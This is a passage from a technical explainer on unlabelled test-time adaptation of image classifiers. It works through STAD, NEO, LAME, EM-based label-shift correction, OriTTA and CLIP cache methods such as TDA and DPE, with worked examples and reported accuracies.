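The update is easy to follow in a plane. Leave out the smoothing term, and treat the old weight as if its direction were known exactly. The weight is (1, 0), pointing to 0°, and the batch contains one example at (0.6, 0.8), which points to 53.1° and belongs fully to the class. With both concentrations at 100,

β = 100 × (1, 0) + 100 × (0.6, 0.8) = (160, 80).

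This points to 26.6°, halfway between the old weight and the example. Scaled to length one, the new weight is (0.89, 0.45). The example's score rises from 0.60 to 0.89, so if its assignment was wrong, the update has made the error harder to reverse. With a responsibility of 50%, the weight would turn 17.1°.

Raising κ_trans to 1,000 gives β = (1060, 80), so the weight turns only 4.3°. With ten such examples in one batch, β is (1600, 800) and the weight again turns 26.6°. The old weight has as much influence as κ_trans / κ_ems examples, in this case ten. If the examples arrive one per batch instead, the weight turns 27° after eight of them.

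| κ_trans | κ_ems | Examples in the batch | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 26.6° |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 4.3° |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 26.6° |

Schirmer and colleagues tried 100 and 1,000 for each concentration and reported the best result for each dataset. For all five class-sorted streams, the best setting was κ_trans = 1,000 and κ_ems = 100. High resistance makes sense there, because misassigned examples in a long run of one class can repeatedly pull other classes' weights towards them.

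An operator without labels can't choose settings such as STAD's concentrations by comparing accuracy. On the yearbook portraits, accuracy stayed at 85.5% for starting concentrations from 50 to 5,000, but STAD then learned the concentrations from the stream. On the other datasets they stayed fixed, so the yearbook result is little evidence of how much their values matter there.

### The same settings in more dimensions

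A concentration of 100 describes a tight cluster on the small yearbook network and a very loose one on the satellite network. STAD uses an approximation from Banerjee and colleagues,

κ ≈ (rD − r³) / (1 − r²),

where r is the length of the average of the vectors, which for a large sample is about the same as their average cosine with the central direction. With 32 dimensions, κ = 100 corresponds to r ≈ 0.86, an angle of about 31°. With 1,024 dimensions, it corresponds to r ≈ 0.10, or 84°, so the model expects members of a class to be almost at right angles to its weight. An operator who copies κ from one network to another is therefore making a different assumption about the data.

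The number of dimensions also affects how long the old weight's influence lasts. A weight's exact direction is uncertain, so STAD uses its expected value, an average over the possible directions. This average has a length below one and gets shorter as the uncertainty grows. After the first update in the worked example, γ is 179, which would give the expected weight a length of 0.92 in 32 dimensions but only 0.17 in 1,024. In 1,024 dimensions, the old weight would therefore count as about a sixth of an example at the next step, instead of a whole one. With κ_trans at 1,000, the length would be 0.63, and the old weight would count as about six examples instead of ten.

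This shrinkage also affects classes that are missing from the stream. With no examples, β points in the same direction as before, so the weight doesn't turn, but if we again ignore smoothing, the formulas shorten the expected weight at every step. In 1,024 dimensions with κ_trans = 1,000, a weight that starts at length one shrinks to 0.61, 0.47 and then 0.39 over three batches, and the class's scores shrink with it. If the code predicts with expected weights, as Schirmer and colleagues' description suggests, the classifier becomes less likely to predict classes that haven't appeared recently. This helps during a long run of one class but hurts when a rare class returns. If the code rescales the weights to length one before predicting, the effect on the scores disappears.

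### What keeps the clusters attached to their classes?

Without labels, clustering can find groups but can't determine which class each group represents, or whether the groups correspond to classes at all. It could group yearbook portraits by lighting or hairstyle as easily as by gender. The old weights reduce this risk by keeping each cluster near the class where it started.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction*, analyse a general form of this safeguard. They penalise an estimate for moving away from a fixed anchor, and show that the best estimate of a class average becomes

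(S + αμ′) / (n + α),

where S is the responsibility-weighted sum of the examples, n is the sum of their responsibilities, μ′ is the anchor and α is its strength. With α = 10, a class with 30 examples gets an average that is 75% new data and 25% anchor. A class with no examples stays at the anchor. With α = 0 there is no anchor, so the common classes dominate the statistics and errors can grow until the method collapses.

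In STAD, the ratio κ_trans / κ_ems plays a similar role to α, but the anchor is the previous weight, so it moves at every step. This lets STAD follow a change to its full extent, but an error at one step becomes part of the anchor for the next.

Corrales and Ríos Insua compare two transition models that illustrate the choice. In a random walk, each step starts from the last position, so noise accumulates and the weights can wander without limit. The alternative pulls the weights back towards the source model:

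θ_t = ρθ_{t−1} + (1 − ρ)μ_0 + noise,

where θ_t is the adapted weights, μ_0 is the source weights and ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.9 and no new evidence, half of any displacement disappears in about seven steps. This would suit temporary changes, such as bad weather in front of a camera. For yearbook portraits it would keep pulling the weights back towards the styles of 1930–1969. STAD-vMF behaves like the random walk, with the source weights as its starting point.

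Schirmer and colleagues tested the transition model by removing it, so STAD fitted each batch as an ordinary mixture without the earlier weights.

| Accuracy (%) | Source model | STAD without transitions | STAD with transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, vMF | 81.30 | 61.03 | 85.50 |
| Yearbook, Gaussian | 81.30 | 57.79 | 86.22 |
| Satellite images, class-sorted, vMF | 68.94 | 68.87 | 86.25 |
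| CIFAR-10-C, vMF | 73.46 | 73.57 | 76.99 |

Without the transition model, STAD relies on clustering alone. Its accuracy on the yearbook portraits then fell about 20 points below that of the unadapted model, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes. On the other two datasets, the version without transitions did about as well as the unadapted model, so all of STAD's gain depended on the transition model.

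Schirmer and colleagues conclude that modelling the dynamics is crucial, but removing the transition model takes away both the ability to follow a drift and the anchor that keeps each cluster attached to its class. A fairer test of whether following the drift matters would compare STAD with a version anchored permanently to the source weights. If that version also scored about 85% on the portraits, most of the benefit would come from having an anchor, even a fixed one. The experiment didn't include this comparison, so it shows that STAD needs its previous weights but not how much it gains from letting the anchor move.

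### Do the weights reach the true class centres?

To check whether STAD's adapted weights matched the classes, Schirmer and colleagues used the labels of CIFAR-10-C to compute the true centre of each class. They increased the severity of each corruption in five stages and measured the angle between the centres and the weights. The true centres moved steadily away from the source weights, but STAD's weights stayed significantly closer to the centres. This is direct evidence that STAD follows a real movement of the classes.

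The corruptions also pushed the true centres closer together, and STAD's weights moved closer together too. Across corruption types and severities, accuracy was generally lower when the weights were closer together. Schirmer and colleagues suggest using the angles between the weights as a warning that the classes are starting to overlap, because measuring them requires no labels.

The source model's accuracy fell from 86.9% at the lowest severity to 56.5% at the highest. Adapting the weights with STAD recovered only part of that loss, raising accuracy at the highest severity to 62.4%.

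### When drift is sudden or the clusters break up

STAD assumes that the data change gradually. In the earlier example in the plane, class A spreads from −25° to 25° and class B from 65° to 115°. If each batch contains many examples and the data turn by 10° per batch, every example stays on the correct side of the boundary and the weights follow the data. After twelve batches, both classes have turned by 120° and the classifier has made no errors.

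Suppose the full 120° turn happens between two batches. All of A is then closer to B's old weight than to A's, and a fifth of B is closer to A's old weight than to B's. A's weight moves to that fifth of B, then shifts over the next few batches to cover the rest of the cluster, while B's weight settles on A. Both weights end up well placed, but STAD gives every example the wrong label. It can't detect the swap from the unlabelled data, because the clusters would look the same if the labels were right. A real shift in hundreds of dimensions would rarely swap two classes so cleanly, but the same error can happen whenever a class jumps closer to another class's weight than to its own.

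STAD also assumes that each class remains a single cluster. If a class contains two groups of examples that look very different, its single weight vector may end up between them, where there are few examples.

STAD follows clusters in the representations, so it can fail when another adaptation method breaks them up. Schirmer and colleagues combined STAD with recomputed batch-normalisation statistics, the simple form of feature-extractor adaptation described earlier. On the yearbook portraits with mixed classes, accuracy rose slightly, from 85.5% to 86.2%, but on satellite images sorted by class it fell from 86.3% to 9.3%. A plot of the representations showed that recomputing the statistics had destroyed the separation between the classes.

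### Tracking the order of the classes instead

A stream can contain useful patterns even if the appearance of each class never changes. For example, a camera that has just photographed a zebra will probably photograph another one. STAD's transition model can't represent this pattern in the order of classes, because it only describes how each class's weight changes over time.

*Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2026) applies state-space modelling to the sequence of labels. Its method, OATTA, changes no weights. Instead, it learns a table of how often each class follows every class, including itself. Suppose the only classes are zebra and antelope, the last image was certainly a zebra, and a zebra follows a zebra 90% of the time. If the classifier gives the next image a 40% chance of being a zebra, OATTA multiplies 0.4 by 0.9 for zebra and 0.6 by 0.1 for antelope.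 Rescaling the two products to sum to 1 gives an 86% chance of a zebra.

OATTA learns its table from the classifier's original predictions, so its corrections can't reinforce themselves. It also checks whether the order of the classes has recently helped predict the classifier's output, and relies mainly on the original predictions when it hasn't. STAD has no comparable way to return to the source model. In tests on images, sensor recordings and text, OATTA raised the unadapted models' accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. It can't follow a change of hairstyle, but it could run alongside a method that can. *TRUST*, a method for finding objects in video, tracks both kinds of change, using stored prototypes for gradual shifts and a Kalman-style filter for the paths of individual objects.

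### The cost of keeping up

On the yearbook network, the Gaussian version of STAD took 3.3 times as long per batch as the unadapted model, somewhat longer than STAD-vMF. On the satellite images, CoTTA, a method that updates all of the network's parameters, took 200 times as long, compared with about 31 times for STAD-vMF.

Most of STAD's thirtyfold slowdown probably comes from its unoptimised code, since the method seems to do too little arithmetic to explain it. Comparing 64 images with 62 class weights of 1,024 entries takes about four million multiplications, and STAD repeats this for each batch in the window. According to Kim and colleagues, passing a single image through ResNet-50, a common image network, takes about 3.8 billion operations. A better implementation could therefore be much faster.

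Until someone writes one, the delay matters in any application that needs quick answers. If the satellite network took 20 milliseconds to process a batch, STAD would take about 0.6 seconds, which is acceptable for a yearbook archive but too slow for a driver-assistance camera. *Tempora* (2026), a framework for evaluating test-time adaptation under time pressure, criticises the usual tests for assuming unlimited processing time, since a prediction that arrives too late to act on is useless.

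## Can a simpler correction work without moving each class weight?

T3A and STAD estimate a separate vector for each class, so they need examples of every class and can't use a change in one class as evidence about another. Four alternatives leave the class weight vectors unchanged. NEO subtracts one shared vector from every representation. LAME adjusts the predictions so that similar inputs in a batch get similar predictions. Class-prior correction rescales the class probabilities to match how common each class has become. OriTTA adjusts the feature extractor so that the representations fit the original weights again.

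The methods differ greatly in how much they have to estimate from unlabelled inputs. The table gives the numbers for a standard vision transformer with 768-entry representations and 1,000 classes.

| Method | What it estimates | How many numbers |
|---|---|---|
| T3A or STAD-vMF | a vector for each class | 768,000 |
| NEO | the average representation | 768 |
| Class-prior correction | the frequency of each class | 1,000 |
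| LAME | class probabilities within one batch | 1,000 per input, none kept |
| OriTTA | scales and offsets of normalisation layers | about 37,000 |

A method with fewer numbers to estimate needs fewer examples, but it can also correct fewer kinds of shift.

### NEO: one shift for every class

Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, keep a running average μ of all the test representations so far and subtract it from each new one. The unchanged last layer then classifies the result. If W holds the class weight vectors and b the biases, the scores are

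W(h − μ) + b = Wh + (b − Wμ).

NEO changes only the biases. It subtracts w_k · μ from the bias of class k, so the boundary between two classes can shift but not rotate.

In the earlier example in the plane, the data turn by 30° and the source model misclassifies a fifth of class A. If the two classes are equally common, the average arrow is (0.18, 0.66), so NEO lowers every score for A by 0.18 and every score for B by 0.66. This moves the boundary from 45° to 65° and removes all the errors without any pseudo-labels. After a turn of 60°, sliding the boundary cuts the errors on class A from 80% to 7%.

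Because NEO gives every input equal weight, the batch size barely affects its accuracy. After adapting on 512 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, it classified the rest with 56.9% accuracy when the 512 arrived one at a time and 57.0% when they arrived in batches of 64. But when the data drift for a long time, equal weighting makes the average lag behind, as T3A's prototypes do. A variant, NEO-Continual, gives recent batches more weight.

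### Why should the average be zero?

For subtracting the average to remove only the shift, the representations must have averaged zero before the shift. Murphy and colleagues justify this assumption with neural collapse, the late-training pattern described earlier in which the class weight vectors line up with the class averages. In this pattern, the representations of each class also bunch together at the class average, and the class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart.

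Suppose the training classes are balanced and training penalises long representations. The best average representation is then zero, because an offset shared by all classes would lengthen the representations without helping to separate them. If a shift later adds the same vector to every representation, the new average equals that vector.

The proof assumes that representations can take any value, but often they can't. Hwang and colleagues object that many networks set negative values to zero just before the last layer, so their representations can't average zero, and that other designs add learned offsets. This is less of a problem for NEO than it seems, because an offset changes a prediction only if it shifts some classes' scores more than others. In the plane, the original data average (0.48, 0.48), and subtracting this lowers both classes' scores equally.

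Murphy and colleagues also checked the assumption directly on a vision transformer. Heavy noise reduced the average cosine similarity between the representations of the noisy and clean images to −0.44. Subtracting the true shift, which they measured using the clean images, raised it to 0.51, and subtracting the test average, as NEO does, raised it to 0.49. Zero was therefore a good substitute for the clean average in this network.

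### How much does NEO gain?

The main tests used the same transformer on four sets of altered images. ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of objects and ImageNet-S contains sketches.

| Accuracy (%) | Source model | T3A | LAME | NEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 55.6 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 59.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 60.3 |
| ImageNet-S | 45.4 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 80.4 | 80.1 | 79.8 | 82.4 |

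In their abstract, Murphy and colleagues attribute the rise from 55.6% to 59.2% to a single batch of 64 images, but their results table gives that figure for 512 images. The discrepancy may not matter much, since they found that images after the first 64 added little. Even one image raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 1.5 points. Much of the average gain came from low-contrast images, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%.

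The comparison puts T3A at a disadvantage because, with 512 images and 1,000 possible classes, most of its support sets received no new images to average. The gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S are also small compared with their margins of error (1.0 and 1.4 points), although NEO gained more than 4 points when it used all 50,000 sketches.

Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also fell or stayed level with NEO in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size. One likely reason is that subtracting the average brought the lengths of the representations closer to those of clean images, and longer representations produce more confident predictions.

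On the convolutional ResNet-50, NEO raised accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 23.7% to 25.7%, while Tent reached 32.1%. But under heavy noise, NEO improved on the source model, while Tent and the other methods that recompute batch statistics fell well below it. Under fog, NEO gained about 3 points and Tent gained almost 28.

### When one class dominates the average

The balanced-class assumption applies to the test stream as well as to the training data. If m_k is the original average of class k and π_k is its share of the stream, then

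μ = shift + Σ_k π_k m_k.

With balanced classes, the last term is zero. Otherwise it points towards the common classes, and subtracting it lowers their scores the most. Suppose the data in the plane don't turn, but class A makes up 90% of the stream. NEO moves the boundary from 45° to 12° and misclassifies about a quarter of class A, while the source model made no errors on that class.

Murphy and colleagues report that adapting with NEO on 50 images from a single class of ImageNet-C raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than 3 points. Neural collapse explains this result, because each class average is equally far from all the other classes' weights, so subtracting it doesn't change the comparisons among those classes. But the test leaves out the class that NEO adapted on, whose score falls the most. This omission matters for uses such as a wildlife camera that films one herd for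 an hour, where the adapted class is the one the classifier has to recognise.

### LAME: making neighbours agree

Long runs of one class are where LAME does best. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, leave the whole network unchanged and correct its output probabilities one batch at a time. If q_i is the model's prediction for input i, LAME looks for new probabilities z_i that minimise

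Σ_i KL(z_i ‖ q_i) − Σ_{i,j} a_ij z_i · z_j.

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the new probabilities move away from the model's. The second term rewards agreement between neighbours. In the main version, a_ij is 1 if input i is among the k nearest neighbours of input j in representation space and 0 otherwise, with k set to 1, 3 or 5.

LAME solves this by repeating one update until the probabilities settle:

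z_ik ∝ q_ik exp(Σ_j a_ij z_jk).

If the model gives an input 45% for A and 55% for B, and its three neighbours each have 80% for A and 20% for B, the neighbours' probabilities add up to 2.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The update multiplies 0.45 by e^2.4 and 0.55 by e^0.6, which gives 83% for A after rescaling. PROGRAM's graph also spreads labels among the inputs in a batch, but it links them through the class prototypes, whereas LAME uses each input's actual neighbours.

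With a batch of one, LAME has no neighbours to sum over, so the exponential of the sum is 1 and the update returns q_i unchanged. If the code counts an input as its own neighbour, the prediction becomes more confident but the top class stays the same. Since LAME carries nothing over between batches, it never improves on the source model when inputs arrive one at a time, however long the stream.

Batch composition matters as well as size. In a random batch of 64 images from 1,000 equally common classes, an image has about a 6% chance of sharing the batch with another of its class, so most of its neighbours pull it towards the wrong class. This probably explains why LAME lost 1.4 points on ImageNet-C in Murphy and colleagues' test. Boudiaf and colleagues themselves found no benefit under covariate shift when classes were well mixed, but an average gain of 6.7 points on streams that arrived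 in class or video order. LAME took about half as long as Tent because it needs no gradients and no second pass through the network. LAME's updates tend to raise confidence, which can harm calibration, as a later section explains.

### Correcting for class frequency

If only the class frequencies have changed, Bayes' rule gives an exact correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, multiply each class probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its frequency in training:

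p_new(k | x) ∝ p_old(k | x) × π_new(k) / π_old(k).

They then rescale the results to sum to one. The whole correction is equivalent to adding log(π_new(k) / π_old(k)) to the score of class k, so, like NEO's, it changes only the biases. Under pure label shift, Bayes' rule raises the score of a class that has become more common, while NEO lowers it.

The operator rarely knows the new frequencies, so Saerens and colleagues estimate them with the EM algorithm, which STAD also uses. Suppose a hospital has trained a model on equal numbers of people with and without a disease, then applies it to ten patients. The model gives two patients a 90% probability of disease and the other eight 20%. EM proceeds as follows:

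1. It averages the ten probabilities, which gives 34% as the first estimate of how common the disease is.
2. It corrects each patient's probability. The ratios are 0.34/0.50 = 0.68 for disease and 0.66/0.50 = 1.32 for no disease, so 90% becomes 82% and 20% becomes 11%.
3. It averages the corrected probabilities, which gives a new estimate of 26%, and returns to step 2.

The estimate settles at 17%, with the two groups of patients at 64% and 5%. A patient the original model would have given 80% now gets 44%, so the predicted class changes.

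Saerens and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two classes, using a small neural network trained on equal numbers of each. When one class made up only 10% of the 1,000 test cases, EM estimated its share at 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting with the true frequencies would have given 94.0%. When the frequencies had not changed, accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 86.9%. They also describe a statistical test that checks whether the frequencies have changed without needing labels. In their ten runs, it detected every change and raised no false alarms.

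### What if the probabilities are wrong?

EM treats the model's probabilities as accurate. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, point out that EM is sure to find the true frequencies only if every class probability is accurate, not just the highest one. In the example in the plane, the softmax gives an arrow at 0° only a 73% probability of belonging to A, although every arrow at that angle does. If the data don't turn and A makes up 90% of the stream, EM wrongly estimates B's frequency as zero and assigns every arrow to A.

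Recalibrating the model on labelled data beforehand helps, but how much depends on the method. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10 the usual method, dividing all the scores by one temperature, left the average predictions further from the true class frequencies than methods that also fit a bias for each class. Zhang and colleagues' method, LEIP, relies less on exact probabilities. It counts the classes of the most confident predictions first, then works down to the less confident ones, correcting each prediction with the class frequencies estimated so far. LEIP estimated the frequencies more accurately than EM on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits.

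Covariate shift is a more serious problem, because it can make a class look more common than it is. When the data in the plane turn by 30°, the source model labels 60% of a balanced stream as B. A correction based on those counts would favour B and push the boundary further in the wrong direction, whereas NEO would move it the right way. An operator who sees B's share of the predictions rise can't tell from that alone which correction to apply. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* addresses the combination of shifts with DART, a method that learns which classes a model tends to confuse and refines its predictions accordingly.

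Small batches make the frequencies noisy, and a class missing from a batch could get an estimated frequency near zero. ROID, a method described in *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), avoids near-zero estimates by adding a constant γ to every class's estimate before rescaling them so they sum to 1. With ten classes and γ = 0.1, an estimate of zero becomes 5%.

Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*, use class frequencies to stabilise adaptation that lowers prediction entropy, as Tent does. When a stream contains only some of the model's classes, lowering entropy gradually shifts the normalisation layers' offsets in favour of those classes, until the model predicts nothing else. To counter this, the researchers add τ log π_k to each score before computing the entropy, where τ sets the strength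 of the adjustment. This logit adjustment already favours the common classes, so training pushes the offsets less in that direction. They estimate π_k from the square roots of the predicted class counts, which makes the estimate less lopsided.

In tests on ImageNet-C streams with only 100 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy was measured on separate images from all 1,000. The source model averaged 18.0%, Tent 23.7%, and Tent with logit adjustment 34.4%. Logit adjustment improved SAR, which already has safeguards against unstable updates, only from 32.6% to 34.5%.

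### OriTTA: moving the representations instead

OriTTA, Hwang and colleagues' method, trains the scales and offsets of the normalisation layers, as Tent does. But instead of lowering entropy, it pulls representations towards fixed targets, which it computes from the source model before deployment:

1. It subtracts the average class weight vector from each weight vector and scales the result to length one. This gives each class an axis, v_k. The subtraction affects no prediction, because a component that all the weights share adds the same amount to every score.
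2. It creates a synthetic image for each class by adjusting random pixels until the source model confidently assigns the image to that class.
3. It chooses a new origin, ω, where the class scores are nearly tied, with a weak pull towards the average representation of the synthetic images.
4. It places each class's target at ω + s v_k, where s is the median distance of the synthetic images' representations from ω.

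OriTTA also discards any part of a representation that has no effect on the differences between scores. On the ResNet-50 that Hwang and colleagues tested, this removes about half of the 2,048 dimensions, and skipping the step lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. Using zero instead of ω as the origin lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on a class-sorted CIFAR-100-C stream.

OriTTA learns from an input only if its representation passes two checks. The representation must lie inside a cone around the axis of its predicted class, and it must be among the closest fifth to the target of those seen so far in that cone. Training then turns the representation towards the axis and, if it lies well beyond the target, also pulls it inwards. Because all inputs share the normalisation layers, this also moves the representations of inputs that failed the checks. The target still depends on the predicted class, so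 if a shift moves an input's representation close to the wrong target, OriTTA will reinforce the mistake.

### A memory that reveals collapse

On a class-sorted stream, thousands of inputs may pass before a class returns, and the model could forget it by then. OriTTA therefore stores one input for each class. The memory starts with the synthetic images, and a recent input replaces the stored one for its predicted class if the prediction's entropy is low enough. After every 30 inputs, OriTTA runs up to 20 stored inputs through the current network and trains the network to bring their representations back to their targets.

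OriTTA also uses this memory to detect collapse, the failure in which a model comes to predict only a few classes. It periodically reclassifies the stored inputs, and a model that hasn't collapsed assigns each one to a different class. If more than 25% of them go to the same class, OriTTA restores the source model and the original memory. A long run of zebras in the stream doesn't trigger a reset by itself, because the memory still holds one input for every class.

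The 25% threshold can't work for every classifier, though. With two classes, as in the yearbook task, at least half of the stored inputs must share a class, so even a perfect model would trigger a reset at every check. The smallest number of classes in Hwang and colleagues' tests was ten.

The experiments tested OriTTA and six other methods on ImageNet-C with a batch size of one. Some tests restored the source model before each new type of corruption, and others let adaptation continue through all 15 types.

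| Accuracy (%), ResNet-50 | Tent | Best of the six | OriTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored, mixed classes | 24.1 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Restored, class-sorted | 24.9 | 46.3 | 49.0 |
| Continuous, mixed classes | 1.3 | 27.3 | 40.8 |
| Continuous, class-sorted | 1.7 | 21.6 | 42.0 |

OriTTA also had the highest average in the other twelve settings, which covered two smaller datasets and a vision transformer. Its lead on the transformer was only 0.4 to 1.3 points. In 100 runs on foggy images, three recent methods fell below 5% accuracy in 33%, 62% and 66% of the runs, and OriTTA never did.

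Much of OriTTA's advantage in continuous adaptation seems to come from its collapse detector. SAR was the best of the other methods on the continuous class-sorted stream, with 21.6% accuracy. Its recovery rule fired about 9,000 times per run, each time restoring a model that had already deteriorated. When Hwang and colleagues replaced that rule with OriTTA's detector and reset, SAR needed only three resets per run and its accuracy rose to 38.5%, not far below OriTTA's 42.0%. An operator could therefore add the detector to a different adaptation method without adopting the rest of OriTTA.

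All these tests used artificial corruptions, and all six competing methods train normalisation layers. The results therefore don't show whether OriTTA is more accurate than NEO, which also works on one input at a time and needs no backpropagation.

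## What changes when the class weights come from text?

The methods described so far start from class weight vectors trained on labelled examples. A vision-language model can instead make a class weight vector from a written description, so an operator can add a class by naming it. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (Dong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes CLIP as the model researchers in this area use most.

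CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors (embeddings) of the same length. Its developers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lowered it for mismatched pairs. To build a classifier, the operator writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns it into an embedding t_k. For an image with embedding h, the probability of class k is

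p_k = exp(cos(h, t_k) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(h, t_j) / τ),

where τ is a temperature. If every embedding has length one, this is an ordinary last layer whose class weight vectors are t_k / τ. With τ = 0.01, cosines of 0.27 and 0.25 give odds of more than 7 to 1.

### The gap between text and images

A text embedding gives every named class a starting prototype, but CLIP's text and image embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of the space, a separation researchers call the modality gap. A gap that was the same for every class would not change predictions, but the gap matters when a method mixes image embeddings into only some of the text prototypes.

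Suppose a picture of a horse has a cosine of 0.30 with the text for "horse", 0.25 with the text for "donkey" and 0.60 with a typical picture of a donkey. If a method averages that donkey picture into the donkey prototype, the horse's cosine with that prototype rises from 0.25 to about 0.53 (assuming the donkey picture has a cosine of 0.30 with its own text). The classifier now labels the horse a donkey, because the donkey prototype has become more like images in general. The problem shrinks once the method has averaged pictures into the horse prototype too.

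### TDA: keep the text weights and add votes

TDA (training-free dynamic adapter), from Karmanov, Guan and colleagues' *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), avoids this mixing. It leaves the text embeddings unchanged and stores individual test images in two caches. The positive cache works like T3A's support sets, keeping the three lowest-entropy image embeddings for each pseudo-label, but TDA doesn't average them into a new weight vector.

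The negative cache holds up to two images per class whose predictions have moderate entropy, between 0.2 and 0.5. TDA marks each of these images with every class to which CLIP gave more than 3% probability. The final score is

score_k = h · t_k + Σ_i L_ik A(h · q_i) − Σ_j M_jk A(h · r_j),

where q_i and r_j are the positive and negative cache entries. L_ik is 1 if entry i has pseudo-label k, M_jk is 1 if entry j carries a mark for class k, and both are otherwise 0. The function A(z) = α exp(−β(1 − z)) gives similar images more influence.

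With β = 5, a cached image with a cosine of 0.8 adds 0.37α to its class's score, and one with a cosine of 0.6 adds 0.14α. TDA sums these amounts, so three images with a cosine of 0.6 add 0.41α to their class, more than a single image with a cosine of 0.8 adds to another. A class with an empty cache gets nothing added to its score.

The TDA paper describes its negative cache in ways that could mislead anyone reimplementing the method. Karmanov and colleagues put a minus sign in both the negative labels and the cache's contribution, so taken literally, the two signs cancel. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) restates the formula with the negative cache subtracted, as above. The TDA paper also says that negative labels mark classes with very low probabilities, but its formula selects classes above the 3% threshold.

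On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, the positive and negative caches each raised accuracy from 59.8% to 60.8% on their own, and to 61.4% together. TDA took 16 minutes to process 50,000 images, compared with 12 for unadapted CLIP. Karmanov and colleagues chose TDA's settings on ImageNet's labelled validation set, then kept them for every other dataset.

### DPE: two prototypes for each class

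Zhang, Stepputtis and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Prototype Evolving for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, adapt the text side as well. Their method, DPE, stores a text prototype t_k for each class and a queue of up to three confident images, whose average is the image prototype v_k. It adds the two similarities:

score_k = h · t_k + A(h · v_k).

Because v_k is an average, a class with three stored images gets no more votes than a class with one.

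For each test image, DPE makes 63 altered copies, such as random crops, and averages the confident predictions. It then takes one gradient step on both sets of prototypes. The step lowers the entropy of the averaged prediction and brings each class's text and image prototypes closer together. DPE uses the adjusted prototypes to classify the image. If CLIP's original prediction was confident enough, it also updates the stored text prototypes:

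t ← ((n − 1)t + t*) / ‖(n − 1)t + t*‖,

where t* is the adjusted version and n counts the confident images so far. Each class's vector is rescaled separately.

Each confident image moves the stored text prototypes by a smaller fraction of its own adjustment than the last, and the thousandth moves them by only about a thousandth. This protects the prototypes from accumulated errors. When Zhang and colleagues kept each image's full adjustment instead, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 21.8%. But the smaller steps also make the prototypes slow to follow a change late in a long stream.

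Evolving the text prototypes added little to DPE's accuracy. With a ResNet-50, DPE scored 63.4% on ImageNet, and 62.9% when Zhang and colleagues stopped carrying the text adjustments over from one image to the next. The temporary adjustments for each image added 1.5 points.

### DOTA and BCA: estimating distributions

A cache of three images per class discards most of the stream. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DOTA*, argue that this makes TDA forget, and estimate a Gaussian distribution for each class instead. The mean starts at the text embedding and moves with each batch:

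μ_k ← (c_k μ_k + Σ_n p_nk h_n) / (c_k + Σ_n p_nk).

Here p_nk is unadapted CLIP's probability that image n belongs to class k, and c_k is the running total of these probabilities for class k, starting at 1. DOTA similarly updates the covariances, which describe how the images spread around the means. As in T3A, the assignments always come from the original model.

To save computation, DOTA averages the covariances over the classes. If Λ is the inverse of that average, each class's Gaussian score reduces, apart from terms shared by all classes, to

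(Λμ_k) · h − ½ μ_k · (Λμ_k).

DOTA is strictly a last-layer method because it gives each class a new weight vector Λμ_k and a bias. It multiplies the resulting scores by a weight λ, which grows with the number of test images up to a limit, and adds them to CLIP's text scores.

λ depends on the whole stream, so it is the same for a class with a thousand images as for one with none. If a class hasn't appeared, its mean is still near its text embedding, across the modality gap from the image embeddings, so its Gaussian score will usually be low.

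BCA (Bayesian class adaptation), by Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, makes a simpler update. It finds the class embedding nearest to the image and, if the match is probable enough, moves the embedding towards it:

μ_s ← normalise((C μ_s + h) / (C + 1)).

The count C starts at a chosen value and rises by one with each update. In the horse and donkey example, with a starting count of 10, the horse's cosine with "donkey" would rise by only about 0.05, but that is still enough for a tie.

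BCA also keeps, for each embedding, the probability of each class given that an image matches that embedding, P(Y | μ_s), which Zhou and colleagues call a prior. The prior starts at 100% for the class the embedding names, and BCA averages in the prediction for each matching image. If an image that matches the embedding for A is predicted to be 80% A and 20% B, and the prior has the weight of nine earlier images, the new prior is 98% A and 2% B.

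Zhou and colleagues motivate BCA's prior with the example of fever, which points to COVID-19 during a pandemic and to a cold at other times. But unlike the class-prior correction of Saerens and colleagues, which estimates class frequencies directly, BCA's prior doesn't measure how common each class is, and the method assumes all the embeddings are equally likely. BCA learns from its own predictions, so it can record which classes CLIP confuses, but it has no independent evidence about which of them is right.

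BCA's printed formulas also omit the temperature. Without it, even a perfect match among 1,000 classes would get a probability below 1%, so a working version must scale the cosines.

### The reported gains

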